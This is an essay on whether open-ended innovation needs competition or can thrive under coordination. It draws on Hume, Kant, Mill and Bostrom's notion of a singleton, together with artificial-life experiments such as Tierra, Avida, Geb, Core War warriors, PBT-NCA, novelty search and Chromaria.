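# Does sustained open-ended innovation require competition, or can it thrive under coordination?

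## What does it mean to ask whether innovation needs competition?

Economists, political philosophers and students of evolution have all asked whether lasting innovation requires competition, usually without much reference to one another. In its most concrete form, the question is whether a world with one ultimate authority would keep inventing for as long as a world of rival powers. Competition here means any situation in which agents or designs succeed at one another's expense, as when two firms want the same customers or two species need the same food. Coordination means arranging many activities under shared rules, a shared plan or a single authority. The two often occur together. Chess players at a tournament, for example, compete for one prize under rules and a timetable that the organiser sets for everyone.

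In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek defended competition as a way of discovering facts that no planner could know beforehand. In 2026, Beren Millidge considered whether a single coordinated agent could innovate without competition. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by the terms.

### Open-ended innovation

Open-ended innovation is the production of significant novelty without end or mere repetition. "Significant" is difficult to define, but the definition needs it, because rolling a pair of dice can produce new sequences of numbers forever and nobody would call that innovation.

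Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as papers or machines, and the observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The observer's expected error in predicting the artifact of time T, after seeing everything up to time t, is ℓ(t, T). The sequence is novel if, for every t and every later T, some still later T′ has a larger error: ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if a longer history always reduces the error: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) for any t′ between t and T. Their example is a student who follows another laboratory's papers. There is always a more surprising paper further ahead, and reading the earlier papers makes each later one easier to predict.

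Random noise fails this test. On a television that shows only static, every frame differs from the ones before it, but an observer soon learns the statistics of static. After that, later frames are no harder to predict than the next one. The remaining unpredictability is pure chance and stays constant, so the static is no longer novel. Hughes and colleagues add a second television, on which someone keeps switching to a new and arbitrary kind of noise. This television can keep surprising the observer, but it fails on learnability because nothing learned from one channel helps with the next.

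Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is watching and for how long. An oracle who already knew perfect play in the board game Go would find nothing new in the strategies of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, though expert players might. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets their definition only up to some time horizon. One example is AdA, an AI agent trained on a very large range of simulated tasks, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month. A historical record can show how long novelty lasted and what was happening when it stopped, but it cannot show that novelty would have gone on for ever, because two centuries of steady invention could still be followed by a plateau in the third.

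Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce surprising and learnable output without becoming any more capable. They study "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward whose average it does not know in advance. For each level of expected reward, they define the bit-equivalent as the least information about the environment that an agent would need to earn that much. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows in proportion to the time elapsed. Having infinitely many actions is not enough to make an environment open-ended in this sense. If the average payoffs of the actions are independent draws from one distribution, the averaged bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Their intuition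 is that what the agent learns about one action does not help it with the others.

Researchers in artificial life, who try to recreate lifelike processes in software, hardware and chemistry, came to the problem earlier and emphasized adaptation. Bedau (1998), in *Four Puzzles about Life*, described the ongoing production of "significantly new kinds of adaptive responses" to new kinds of challenges and opportunities. On this view, a novelty has to be useful to its bearer. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it always reacts to the same kind of change in the same kind of way. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, mention a simple model by Hintze that endlessly generates new entities, all statistically much alike, and they call the resulting diversity trivial. The observer that Hughes and colleagues imagine would presumably tire of Hintze's model too.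 In other cases the two approaches lead to different judgments. If a court's poets kept devising subtler verse forms, the court might be open-ended for a devoted reader of poetry, while someone who followed Bedau would ask what new difficulty the forms had overcome.

Open-endedness has no generally accepted definition. In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) compare several definitions from artificial life. One requires that complexity can increase indefinitely, while another requires only that new forms keep appearing instead of "grinding to a halt" at some optimum. They found no agreed measure of open-endedness either. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still reports a lack of full consensus on the definition.

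Two of Bedau's remarks about evolution also apply to societies. First, adaptation is intermittent, so a quiet period does not prove that the process has ended. Second, natural selection, the form of competition people usually associate with evolution, is neither necessary nor sufficient for continuing novelty. Learning can also produce new adaptations, and populations under selection often settle into a stable state in which mutations yield only slight variants of familiar designs. Innovation may therefore be possible without competition, which may not be enough to produce it anyway.

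### One authority or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could even be a moral code, if everyone accepted and enforced it and it was detailed enough to direct the behaviour of the whole world. A government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers exist and none can control the rest.

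A singleton may contain many independent agents. Bostrom stresses that it "need not be monolithic" and compares it with a liberal democracy, whose inhabitants pursue quite different goals under one government. Firms in a singleton could still compete for customers, and laboratories could still race for a result, but the highest agency would have no rival. Conversely, a multipolar world could consist of three empires that each forbid every kind of competition at home. The choice between a singleton and a multipolar world is therefore different from the choice between a free market and central planning, since either economic system could exist in either kind of world.

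Bostrom thinks that rival states offer a protection that a bad singleton would lack. If one state stagnates, others may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, inventions from abroad may filter in, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform. Conquest is a form of competition, but a foreign invention or a good example can spread without any contest, as long as people somewhere else do things differently. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might deliberately maintain "an internal ecology of different societies" to reduce the risk of stagnation. This policy would have to reproduce the variety of a multipolar world and leave the internal societies free to reject the centre's opinion, which is harder to guarantee when the centre can withdraw that freedom.

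### What competition may supply

Competition can contribute to innovation in four ways, which arguments about it often fail to distinguish. It can supply variation, because rivals try different approaches. It can put pressure on people to change what they do. It can provide evaluators who decide, at least partly independently of one another, which new attempts deserve to continue. And it can remove incumbents, the established firms, designs, states or ideas that new ones might displace.

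The contest between the physics of René Descartes and Isaac Newton involved all of them. The Scottish philosopher Hume described its reception in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), while the outcome was still in some doubt. Descartes had explained the motions of the planets by whirlpools of fine matter that carried them round the sun. Newton's invention, the theory of universal gravitation, explained them by a force that acts between all bodies. These two systems gave Europe variation. The French were strongly attached to Descartes, and according to Hume, readers in other nations soon found the weak sides of his philosophy. Newton also met his severest critics abroad. These foreign readers were independent evaluators, since they had little reason to defer to either nation's pride, and their objections put pressure on both camps to improve their arguments. Removal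 followed when the Cartesian system, the incumbent in France, eventually lost its place. Hume, writing before that was complete, said only that Newton's theory would probably triumph.

Each of the four could in principle come from something other than competition. A patron might pay for two theories at once, or a prize with a fixed standard might spur someone who has no opponent. Funding that lapses after ten years removes an incumbent whether or not a challenger has appeared. Independent judgement looks hardest to replace. If a single academy trains, appoints and pays all the referees in a field, they may share its blind spot and all turn down the same good idea. This is an example of correlated failure, in which many attempts fail at once because they share an assumption, a method or an evaluator. Hume believed that something similar happened in medieval Europe, where the Catholic church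 gathered all learning under one head and the schools admitted only the philosophy of Aristotle's followers.

### Three claims

The claim that innovation needs competition can mean that it needs rivals at the top level. If so, every singleton would eventually stop producing significant novelty, however freely its citizens competed with one another. A weaker claim is that innovation needs competition somewhere in the system. A singleton could then keep innovating if its firms or research groups competed, but not if it suppressed that competition. A third possibility is that innovation doesn't need competition at any level, because other arrangements can provide the same benefits.

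People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. Suppose a study found that firms with rivals invent more than monopolies do. Those firms operate under a common government that enforces their contracts and patents, so the finding would support competition inside a system but leave open whether governments need rivals of their own. Saying that innovation needs competition is also a stronger claim than saying it benefits from competition. A singleton that invented at half the speed of a multipolar world, but never stopped, would count against the claim that rivals at the top are necessary.

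Endless learning does not logically require an opponent. Zhu and Van Roy prove this for a problem called the insatiable linear bandit. An agent faces an infinite list of items, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve centred on minus one, and earns the total value of the items it selects. Roughly one item in six is worth having. One agent working alone can keep learning at the rate that their definition of endless learning requires. But the problem assumes that good items never run out and that the agent receives a noisy but unbiased report of every reward. A society can't count on either. Its members have to keep wanting to look for new ideas, and they have to recognise a good one even when it threatens an old one.

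### Hume, Kant and Mill

Hume came closest to the claim about rivals at the top. He held that nothing favours learning more than a number of neighbouring and independent states "connected together by commerce and policy". He treated emulation among the neighbours as the obvious benefit and did not dwell on it. He cared more about how small territories limit power and reputation. In a large state, most people hardly notice an act of oppression in a distant part, whereas in a small one everybody soon hears of it. Neighbouring countries with different prejudices likewise check the spread of a doctrine that has become fashionable in one of them. Hume's model was Greece, with its many quarrelling cities and one language. He contrasted it with China, a vast empire under one law, where the authority of Confucius spread easily and, he supposed, slowed the sciences.

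Other parts of the essay complicate a simple case for rivalry. Hume thought that a nation could suffer from importing its neighbours' arts in too perfect a form. He believed Italian paintings had discouraged English painters, because a beginner who compares his first efforts with a masterpiece gives up. Competition with a strong incumbent can evidently stop the effort it is supposed to encourage. He even suspected that interruptions in learning would help by overthrowing old authorities, if they did not also destroy so many books. Such interruptions would remove incumbents without any competitor. Hume also acknowledged that this kind of evidence is weak, because few people in any country cultivate the sciences, and what depends on a few people owes much to chance.

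Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) attributes progress to "unsocial sociability", the tendency of people to want to live together while each wants everything his own way. The resistance they meet from one another rouses them from laziness. Without it, they would live as contentedly as shepherds and their talents would stay undeveloped. Kant compared society to a forest, where trees grow tall and straight because they compete for air and light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. Without law, the passions behind this rivalry make people unbearable to one another. Kant thought these passions did the most good in a civic union that sets limits on everyone's freedom, so his argument supports competition within a coordinated system.

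Kant was less sure about rivalry between states. He observed that none could neglect its internal culture without losing power and influence among the others, which is an argument for keeping them as rivals. Yet he also thought that war and constant preparation for it stunted human development, and would eventually drive states into a union with a common power over them. He recognized that under such a union "the vitality of mankind may fall asleep". He answered that the union would still contain a principle of balance among people's actions and counteractions, but gave little detail about how it would work. He was confident that things would turn out well because he believed that Nature has a purpose for the species. Without that belief, a reader can still accept his account of how opposition stirs people to effort, but has less reason to expect a world union to preserve that opposition.

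In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher Mill argued that because people are fallible, there should be different "experiments of living" to prove in practice what each way of life is worth. He called liberty the only unfailing source of improvement because it allows as many independent centres of improvement as there are individuals. Mill credited Europe's progress to the differences among its peoples and classes, who followed many paths and each eventually accepted what was good in the others. They often tried to force their own path on their neighbours, and he thought Europe progressed because those attempts rarely had lasting success. His argument doesn't require one experiment to defeat another, or the experimenters to live under separate governments.

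Mill feared that Europe would become uniform. His warning example was China, which he said had stood still for thousands of years, though that description ignores inventions such as gunpowder and printing. He thought Europe's uniformity would allow constant change, provided everyone changed together, as people do when fashions in dress change once or twice a year. Among its causes he listed education, better communications and the growth of commerce, which opened even the highest objects of ambition "to general competition" and so spread the desire to rise through every class. On this account, competition can keep up the pressure on people while making them less varied, because they are all trying to win the same things.

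## Does competition keep artificial worlds producing novelty?

Mill suspected that competition makes people more alike, but he could observe only one course of European history. Researchers in artificial life can run the same simulated history many times, with and without competition. They fill a computer's memory with programs that copy themselves imperfectly, then let selection determine the outcome by keeping or copying some variants and dropping others.

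Novelty in an artificial world can mean continual change, rising complexity or lasting diversity, and a world can have any one of these without the others. Continual change requires only that other forms keep replacing successful ones, so players who cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back achieve it without inventing anything. Complexity rises when later forms do things that require more machinery. Diversity lasts if different forms continue to coexist.

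### Tierra and Avida

In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer for self-copying programs. He began each run, as described in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, with one 80-instruction program in a memory that could hold about 60,000 instructions. The program could only reproduce. It measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory of that size, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time and started the copy running. Tierra gave every program regular turns on the processor. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, a routine Ray called the reaper began deleting programs, roughly in order of age, though errors moved a program towards the front of the queue. Copying mistakes and other random changes supplied variation. A program that needed fewer steps to copy itself left more copies before the reaper deleted it,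 and because memory was limited, those copies displaced other programs.

The reaper removed existing creatures whether or not anything better was ready to replace them. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without it, the creatures would live forever and leave no room for new ones. So even in this very competitive world, a central routine helped make room for new creatures, a role people usually credit to rivals.

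Programs in Tierra could not overwrite one another, but they could read and run one another's instructions. One copying error produced a parasite of 45 instructions that lacked the copying routine and could reproduce only by using a nearby host's. Programs of 79 instructions then appeared that resisted this parasite, followed by a parasite of 51 instructions that evaded the resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction. Later hyper-parasites could copy themselves only next to their own kind, and cheats of 27 instructions inserted themselves between them. Ray had designed none of these relationships. They were a case of coevolution, in which two or more populations change in response to one another. Biologists call this kind of coevolution an arms race, because each side's improvement puts pressure on the other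 to respond.

In Tierra, competition for memory and processor time reduced diversity, but another form of competition, parasitism, preserved some of it. Ray switched off mutation and ran self-copying programs of 20 different sizes together. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the trial with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. The parasites may have helped because they die off when their hosts become scarce, which gives the hosts a chance to recover.

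Taylor (2014) reports in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* that every run of Ray's system eventually came to a standstill, although Ray thought he was already seeing open-ended evolution. New variants still appeared, but they made no difference to survival. Where Ray's settings favoured small programs, the number of processor steps needed to make one copy fell from 839 to 146 and then stopped falling. Some runs reached a program of 22 instructions, while others never got below 27 or 30, so at least some of them got stuck on an inferior design.

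In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish found that programs also grew without becoming more complex. During a run of six billion instructions, with settings that favoured neither small nor large programs, they grew from 80 instructions to 526. He measured complexity by estimating how much of each program's code affected its behaviour. Code carries little information if almost any change to it leaves the behaviour the same. The original program contained about 70 instructions' worth of information, but a 397-instruction program from more than halfway through the run contained only 34. Standish allowed that complexity might increase in a longer run, but noted a common view that such programs quickly exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment.

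Avida, which Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Chris Adami developed in 1993, gives each program its own cell on a grid. Programs still compete for room, but they can earn extra processor time by solving logic problems that the experimenter has chosen. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* criticizes this arrangement because the programs do not interact directly, and the experimenters have to add outside tasks to prevent stagnation. Complexity did increase in Avida, but Taylor points out that in a well-known experiment the designers supplied the drive toward it themselves, with nine rewards for progressively harder functions. Greater complexity also need not bring diversity. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* assumes that one species will come to dominate a world of 3,600 programs with a single niche, or way of making a living.

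These worlds may have stopped producing novelty partly because they were small and the runs were short. Taylor thinks the deeper problem was that the programs had few ways of affecting one another. Tierra's language let a program find, read and run a neighbour's code, so parasitism and its variants evolved, but little else could. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) adds that the ban on overwriting, which kept programs from destroying one another, also isolated them. Taylor contrasts this with Karl Sims's virtual creatures, which evolved bodies as well as behaviour and fought in pairs for possession of a cube. Because Sims simulated ordinary physics, a creature could push, block or grab in ways he had not specified in advance, and the fights produced some of the most impressive results in the field. Even fierce competition will probably stop producing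 novelty quite soon if the competitors have few ways to compete.

### Geb and the test for unbounded evolution

Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes a world called Geb that seems to have kept producing novelty. Up to 400 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each has a small neural network, which grows according to rules in the agent's genes and receives signals from the networks of nearby agents. The network determines whether the agent turns, moves forward, reproduces with the agent in front or kills it, and reproduction does not depend on a score assigned from outside.

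In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while fighting and reproducing at the same time. Its members kept one another active with their signals. Then "rebels" evolved, which detected these signals and turned to face the circling agents.

To find out whether such changes continued, Channon used a test that Mark Bedau and Norman Packard had devised. It treats a population as a collection of components, which in Geb are parts of the genetic rules. The activity of component i at time t, a_i(t), is the number of time steps for which the component has existed so far, or zero if it has disappeared. The total activity is the sum over all components present:

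A(t) = Σ a_i(t)

A useful component tends to persist, so it keeps adding to total activity. The test also measures new activity, which comes from components that have lasted long enough to look useful but are not yet among the oldest. A system passes if its total activity grows without bound while its new activity stays above zero. Requiring growth in total activity rules out a mere succession of fashions, while requiring new activity rules out a population that just keeps one old invention forever.

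Components can also persist by luck, so the experimenter runs a "shadow" population alongside the real one. Births and deaths happen at the same times in both, but in the shadow population the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Persistence counts as adaptation only where it exceeds persistence in the shadow population.

Geb passed the test in a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million reproductions. Channon called it the first autonomous artificial system to do so, then looked for weaknesses in the test. His main criticism was that the shadow drifts over a long run until its genes are quite different from the real population's, so it is a poor guide to what luck would have preserved there. He also objected to using average activity, because if the number of components is limited, a single one that never disappears can push the average up indefinitely.

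Channon revised the test to meet both criticisms. He reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps, counted a component only if it survived in the real population but not in the shadow, and looked at the median as well as the average. Geb usually passed again, though three of the 20 new runs effectively ended in extinction and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

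Calling Geb "unbounded" still extrapolates from a finite record. The test also does not show what the novelties were. Channon could identify the early inventions but not most of the later ones, because many of the later networks were too complicated to understand. Diversity was limited from the start, since the grid had little room for more than a couple of species. Packard and colleagues report that the greatest complexity of an individual in Geb rises only logarithmically as researchers enlarge the world and the networks together, so each doubling in size adds about the same amount of complexity. On this evidence, competition in Geb produced prolonged adaptive change and a slow growth of complexity with scale, without much diversity.

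### Parasites that evolve with their hosts

Geb had no comparison group in which agents evolved without opponents. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compares Avida populations that evolved with parasites to populations that evolved without them.

A host in their experiment obtained resources by performing at least one of nine logic functions. Its only built-in logic operation was NAND, whose output is false only when both inputs are true. The number of NANDs a function requires therefore measures its complexity. NOT requires one. EQU, which checks whether two inputs are equal, requires five, and the shortest program for it has nearly 20 instructions that must work together exactly. Harder functions earned no greater reward. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took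 80 per cent of the host's processor time.

Every population began with hosts that could perform only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Complexity increased a little even without parasites, because the hosts started as simple as possible and random change could only make them more complex. In a third treatment, Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through. Those hosts ended up less complex than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex than those that never had any.

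Zaman and colleagues rejected an arms race as a sufficient explanation. A hard function such as EQU gives a host no general protection, because any parasite that also performs EQU can infect it. An easy function such as NOT can still protect a host from parasites that don't perform it. The two populations could therefore have cycled among easy functions, with hosts abandoning NOT for another one and returning to it once the parasites had changed too.

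A kind of "memory" in the parasite population prevented this, because the parasites kept the ability to infect types of host that had become rare. Parasites often performed four or five functions, whereas most hosts performed one. Returning to an abandoned function therefore did not protect hosts, and they usually had to escape by performing one their ancestors had not tried. Hosts had used the easy functions first, so the new ones tended to be harder.

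To check this explanation, Zaman and colleagues pitted individuals against each other instead of populations. They selected one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Because they kept only one parasite each time, parasites gained little from being able to infect earlier hosts. The resulting hosts were no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites. The added complexity in the population experiments therefore came from facing a varied population of parasites, not from continual conflict alone.

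Parasites also preserved diversity among the hosts. In a typical population with parasites, the surviving hosts' last common ancestor had lived only 3 per cent of the way into the run, so several lineages had persisted almost from the beginning. Without parasites, that ancestor had lived 70 per cent of the way in. Hosts with parasites also became better at changing, as single mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common as in hosts without parasites.

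But the increase in complexity had a limit. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that already performed EQU, complexity fell at first as the hosts escaped parasites by switching to simpler functions, then settled at about the same level as in the runs that started with NOT. The experiment had only nine functions, none harder than EQU, so it could not have shown complexity rising indefinitely. It does show that coevolution can raise complexity and keep it high while maintaining diversity.

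### Pressure from a script

Two more of Zaman and colleagues' treatments come close to testing whether a planner could gain the benefits of rivals by writing a series of challenges in advance instead. In one, they took the mixture of parasites from the midpoint of an earlier run and kept its proportions fixed. In the other, they changed the mixture over time exactly as it had changed in an earlier run. In both, the hosts could evolve, but the parasites no longer responded to them.

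Both scripts produced more complex hosts than having no parasites, but less complex hosts than live coevolution. The hosts also drove the replayed parasites extinct more often, in 30 runs compared with 12 of the original 50. The replay had plenty of variety and change, but it lacked a response to what these particular hosts were doing. Similarly, if a defence ministry based ten years of mock attacks on the record of an old war, its engineers would learn something, but the attacks would increasingly miss the weaknesses of the machines they were building.

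This counts against a planner who does not watch the results. Neither treatment included an authority that observed the hosts and chose new parasites in response, so the experiment does not show how well a responsive planner would do. Such a planner would have to find the hosts' weaknesses about as quickly as a large population of mutating parasites does, which may be difficult but does not seem impossible.

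Opponents may not be needed if the planner already knows the goal. In an earlier Avida study that Zaman and colleagues cite, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations without parasites when the experimenters rewarded the eight simpler functions with extra processor time, giving more for the harder ones. That is at least as good as the 17 of 50 with parasites, though the two experiments were not identical. However, the experimenters knew that EQU existed and that simpler functions were its building blocks. The parasites led hosts to EQU without anyone specifying the intermediate steps, and inventors more often work without knowing those steps in advance.

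### A growing list of old champions

In 1961, programmers at Bell Labs invented Darwin, a game in which small programs competed for a computer's memory. The programmers played for only a few weeks, until one of them wrote a program that nobody could beat. Core War, a similar game from 1984, has lasted much longer. Its programs, called warriors, share a memory and try to make one another crash.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice she must keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the idea that species must keep adapting because their rivals do.

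The procedure begins with a single warrior, w₀. The language model writes new programs and alters existing ones, and simulated battles determine which of them do best. The winner of the first round, w₁, is the program that does best against w₀. In round t, the search looks for the warrior with the highest expected fitness against all the earlier champions:

w_t = arg max E[Fitness(w; {w₀, …, w_{t−1}})]

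The expectation is an average over random starting positions. At each moment of a battle, the warriors still running split a fixed reward equally, so a warrior gains both by surviving and by eliminating others. The old champions never change. Within each round, an algorithm called MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each behavioural type to keep the search from narrowing too soon.

Kumar and colleagues first tried single rounds against fixed opponents, evolving a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3 per cent of those programs, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average evolved warrior could win or draw against only 27.9 per cent of them, because it had adapted too closely to its own opponent.

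Kumar and colleagues then carried out 96 runs of many rounds, each from a different starting warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. The champions became more general over time, meaning that they could beat or draw with a larger share of these programs. Champions from independent runs also came to behave more alike. Their results against each of the human-written programs became more similar, although their source code remained as varied as before.

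The convergence was weak and visible only in statistics over many runs. If the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Change within each run also slowed, partly because of the method, in which each new champion is a smaller fraction of a growing list of opponents. Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether the warriors became more complex. Their competition made warriors more robust and kept them changing, though more and more slowly, and it preserved diversity of code better than diversity of behaviour. That gives Mill's suspicion some support. Independent powers facing the same contest might likewise come to act more alike, even if each has its own way of doing so.

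A longer list also reduced cycles in which warrior a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. When each new warrior had to face the last ten champions instead of only the most recent one, the number of such cycles fell by 77 per cent. Like the parasites' memory in Avida, the archive of champions made it harder to succeed with a trick that had already failed. This did not require living rivals, since one group of researchers kept the entire list. But each new warrior faced a different challenge, because every round added a program that had succeeded against the earlier ones.

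### Selecting whole worlds

*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) starts from a world in which competition often fails to sustain anything interesting. In this world, a Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automaton, several small neural networks compete for territory on a grid. Each network takes a cell's immediate surroundings as input and proposes a change to the cell, including values for attack and defence. The cell's new state is a blend of the proposals, weighted towards networks whose attack and defence values do better against the others. A network whose share of a cell falls below 40 per cent loses the cell. At regular intervals, every network adjusts itself to hold more territory. Random background disturbances also wear down undefended cells.

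These networks never stop learning and always have opponents to learn from, but unless the researchers chose the settings carefully, the worlds often froze, dissolved into noise or ended with one network in control of everything. Berdica and colleagues explain that once a pattern of interaction becomes dominant, further learning tends to reinforce it. Each network learns to improve its own position, and nothing rewards it for keeping the world as a whole interesting.

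Their solution, PBT-NCA, adds an outer loop that selects entire worlds. It runs 30 worlds in parallel and gives each a two-part score. The first part compares the world's recent history with an archive of past behaviour, using statistics such as how much territory each network holds and how quickly control changes. The second uses an image-recognition model to measure how different the world looks from the other 29. Every five rounds, the program replaces roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of the worlds with altered copies of high-scoring ones. The copies keep what their parents' networks have learned, so they continue developing from that point.

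Berdica and colleagues compared PBT-NCA with two baselines. Worlds with the original fixed settings turned into noise, while a random search over settings, with the same number of worlds and the same running time, found some regular cycles. Over 500 rounds, PBT-NCA produced travelling spirals, shape-shifting blobs that moved across the grid, and clusters that sent out groups of cells to colonize distant territory. Its average score fell at first and then rose steadily, and worlds with more networks retained more novelty late in the run.

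In worlds with seven networks, several coexisted in practically every frame. The mixture averaged about 2.3 bits of entropy, or 82 per cent of the maximum, so no single network had taken over. Berdica and colleagues also calculated an "effective complexity", which is zero for both perfect order and pure noise and high only for patterns that are both varied and structured. It averaged 0.21 and stayed fairly level during the later runs. These figures are evidence of lasting diversity and sustained complexity, but not of rising complexity. The evidence for continuing novelty is less independent, because the rising score is the one the outer loop selects for. The comparison with the baselines also depended mainly on how the worlds looked.

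The outer loop is a form of competition, since a world survives at the expense of another. But the worlds do not fight each other, and one evaluator sets the standard for all of them. This resembles a version of Bostrom's singleton that contains many different societies and gives more resources to those least like the rest. Territorial rivalry supplied much of the activity inside each world, while the central rule prevented that rivalry from settling into a single pattern. However, Berdica and colleagues warn that their image model may favour the kinds of difference that people notice in natural pictures. If neither the model nor the territorial statistics detected a world's novelty, that world would get a low score and the program would discard it.

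## Can evolution and search stay inventive without contests?

PBT-NCA kept its simulated worlds varied by favouring those that differed most from the rest. Researchers had applied the same idea to individual designs years earlier, and some then went further by letting any design that met a basic requirement reproduce. Their experiments remove particular kinds of competition but keep the rest of evolution, so they help show which benefits of competition can come from something else.

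### Rewarding difference

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores each design by how close it comes to a goal and breeds from the highest scorers. This fails when reaching the goal requires first moving away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull and lets go only after you push your fingers further in. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards designs for behaving differently from earlier ones.

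The experimenter first chooses how to describe a behaviour, for instance by the place where a robot ends up. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It scores a new behaviour x by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μ_k, in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i)

The designs with the highest scores reproduce, and any design that scores above a threshold enters the archive.

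Suppose robots travel along a corridor and the archive contains robots that stopped 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres from the start. Let k be 2, and ignore the current population. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. One that stops at 6 metres scores 3.5, the average of 3 and 4, and one that stops at 12 metres scores 5.5, the average of 2 and 9. With a threshold of 3, the last two enter the archive. The next robot to stop at 12 metres scores only 1, because one neighbour is on the same spot and the other is 2 metres away.

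Lehman and Stanley compared goal-based search with novelty search on simulated wheeled robots in two mazes. Goal-based search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, while novelty search rewarded them for finishing where few others had. In the easier maze, both methods produced a successful robot in all 40 runs, but novelty search took 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for goal-based search. In the harder maze, which had dead ends close to the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, goal-based search in 3, and choosing parents at random in 4.

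Novelty search also outperformed goal-based search at evolving controllers for a two-legged robot, which at first fell over. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for goal-based search. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from goal-based search travelled 6.8 metres. Once the program has found a few ways to fall, a robot can do something new only by staying upright for a while, so walking appears without being set as a goal.

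Novelty search's success in the maze depended partly on the walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could collect high novelty scores by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning to navigate. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for goal-based search. Even inside a closed maze, the program could go on for ever finding robots that stop in slightly different places, and Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would find these late discoveries underwhelming. Novelty search keeps producing different behaviours, but something else has to make them important.

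It also keeps a form of competition. The maze population was fixed at 250, so a robot with an unusual behaviour reproduced at the expense of a more ordinary one. But the robots gained by going where others had not been, whereas every warrior in the Core War experiments had to beat much the same opponents, and the champions of separate runs grew more alike.

### Good enough to reproduce

A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail requirement for reproducing, with no extra reward for doing better. Lehman and Stanley introduced one in 2010 to deal with the open maze, where robots that left the maze were not allowed to reproduce. Living things face a similar test, since a lineage continues if its members survive long enough to reproduce, however they manage it. An exam with a pass mark works the same way, because one candidate's success does not make it harder for others to pass, as it would if only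 the ten best could pass.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied the difficulty of the test for reproducing in a world called Chromaria. Its inhabitants are coloured shapes that steer themselves with neural networks. To reproduce, a creature has to move away from its birthplace and "plant" itself on ground whose mixture of colours resembles its own. Its body then becomes part of the ground, adding new colours for later creatures to match. Successful creatures join a queue of at most 100 parents, who take turns to reproduce, and a closer match brings no extra offspring. When the queue is full, each new parent replaces the oldest.

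They ran the world 50 times, for 350,000 reproductions each, and sorted the possible mixtures of body colour into 216 classes.

| Colour match required | Runs | Average number of classes filled | Typical course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Very little change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady and orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | Early chaos, then a standstill |

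With no criterion, creatures that did nothing useful reproduced as readily as the rest. Mutations eroded the ability to plant until no creature tried, and all ten worlds stopped changing. With a criterion of any strictness, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over a run. So Chromaria needed selection but not contests, and selection that was too strict held it back almost as badly as none. However, the worlds with lenient criteria filled every class, so this measure could not have registered any further novelty in them.

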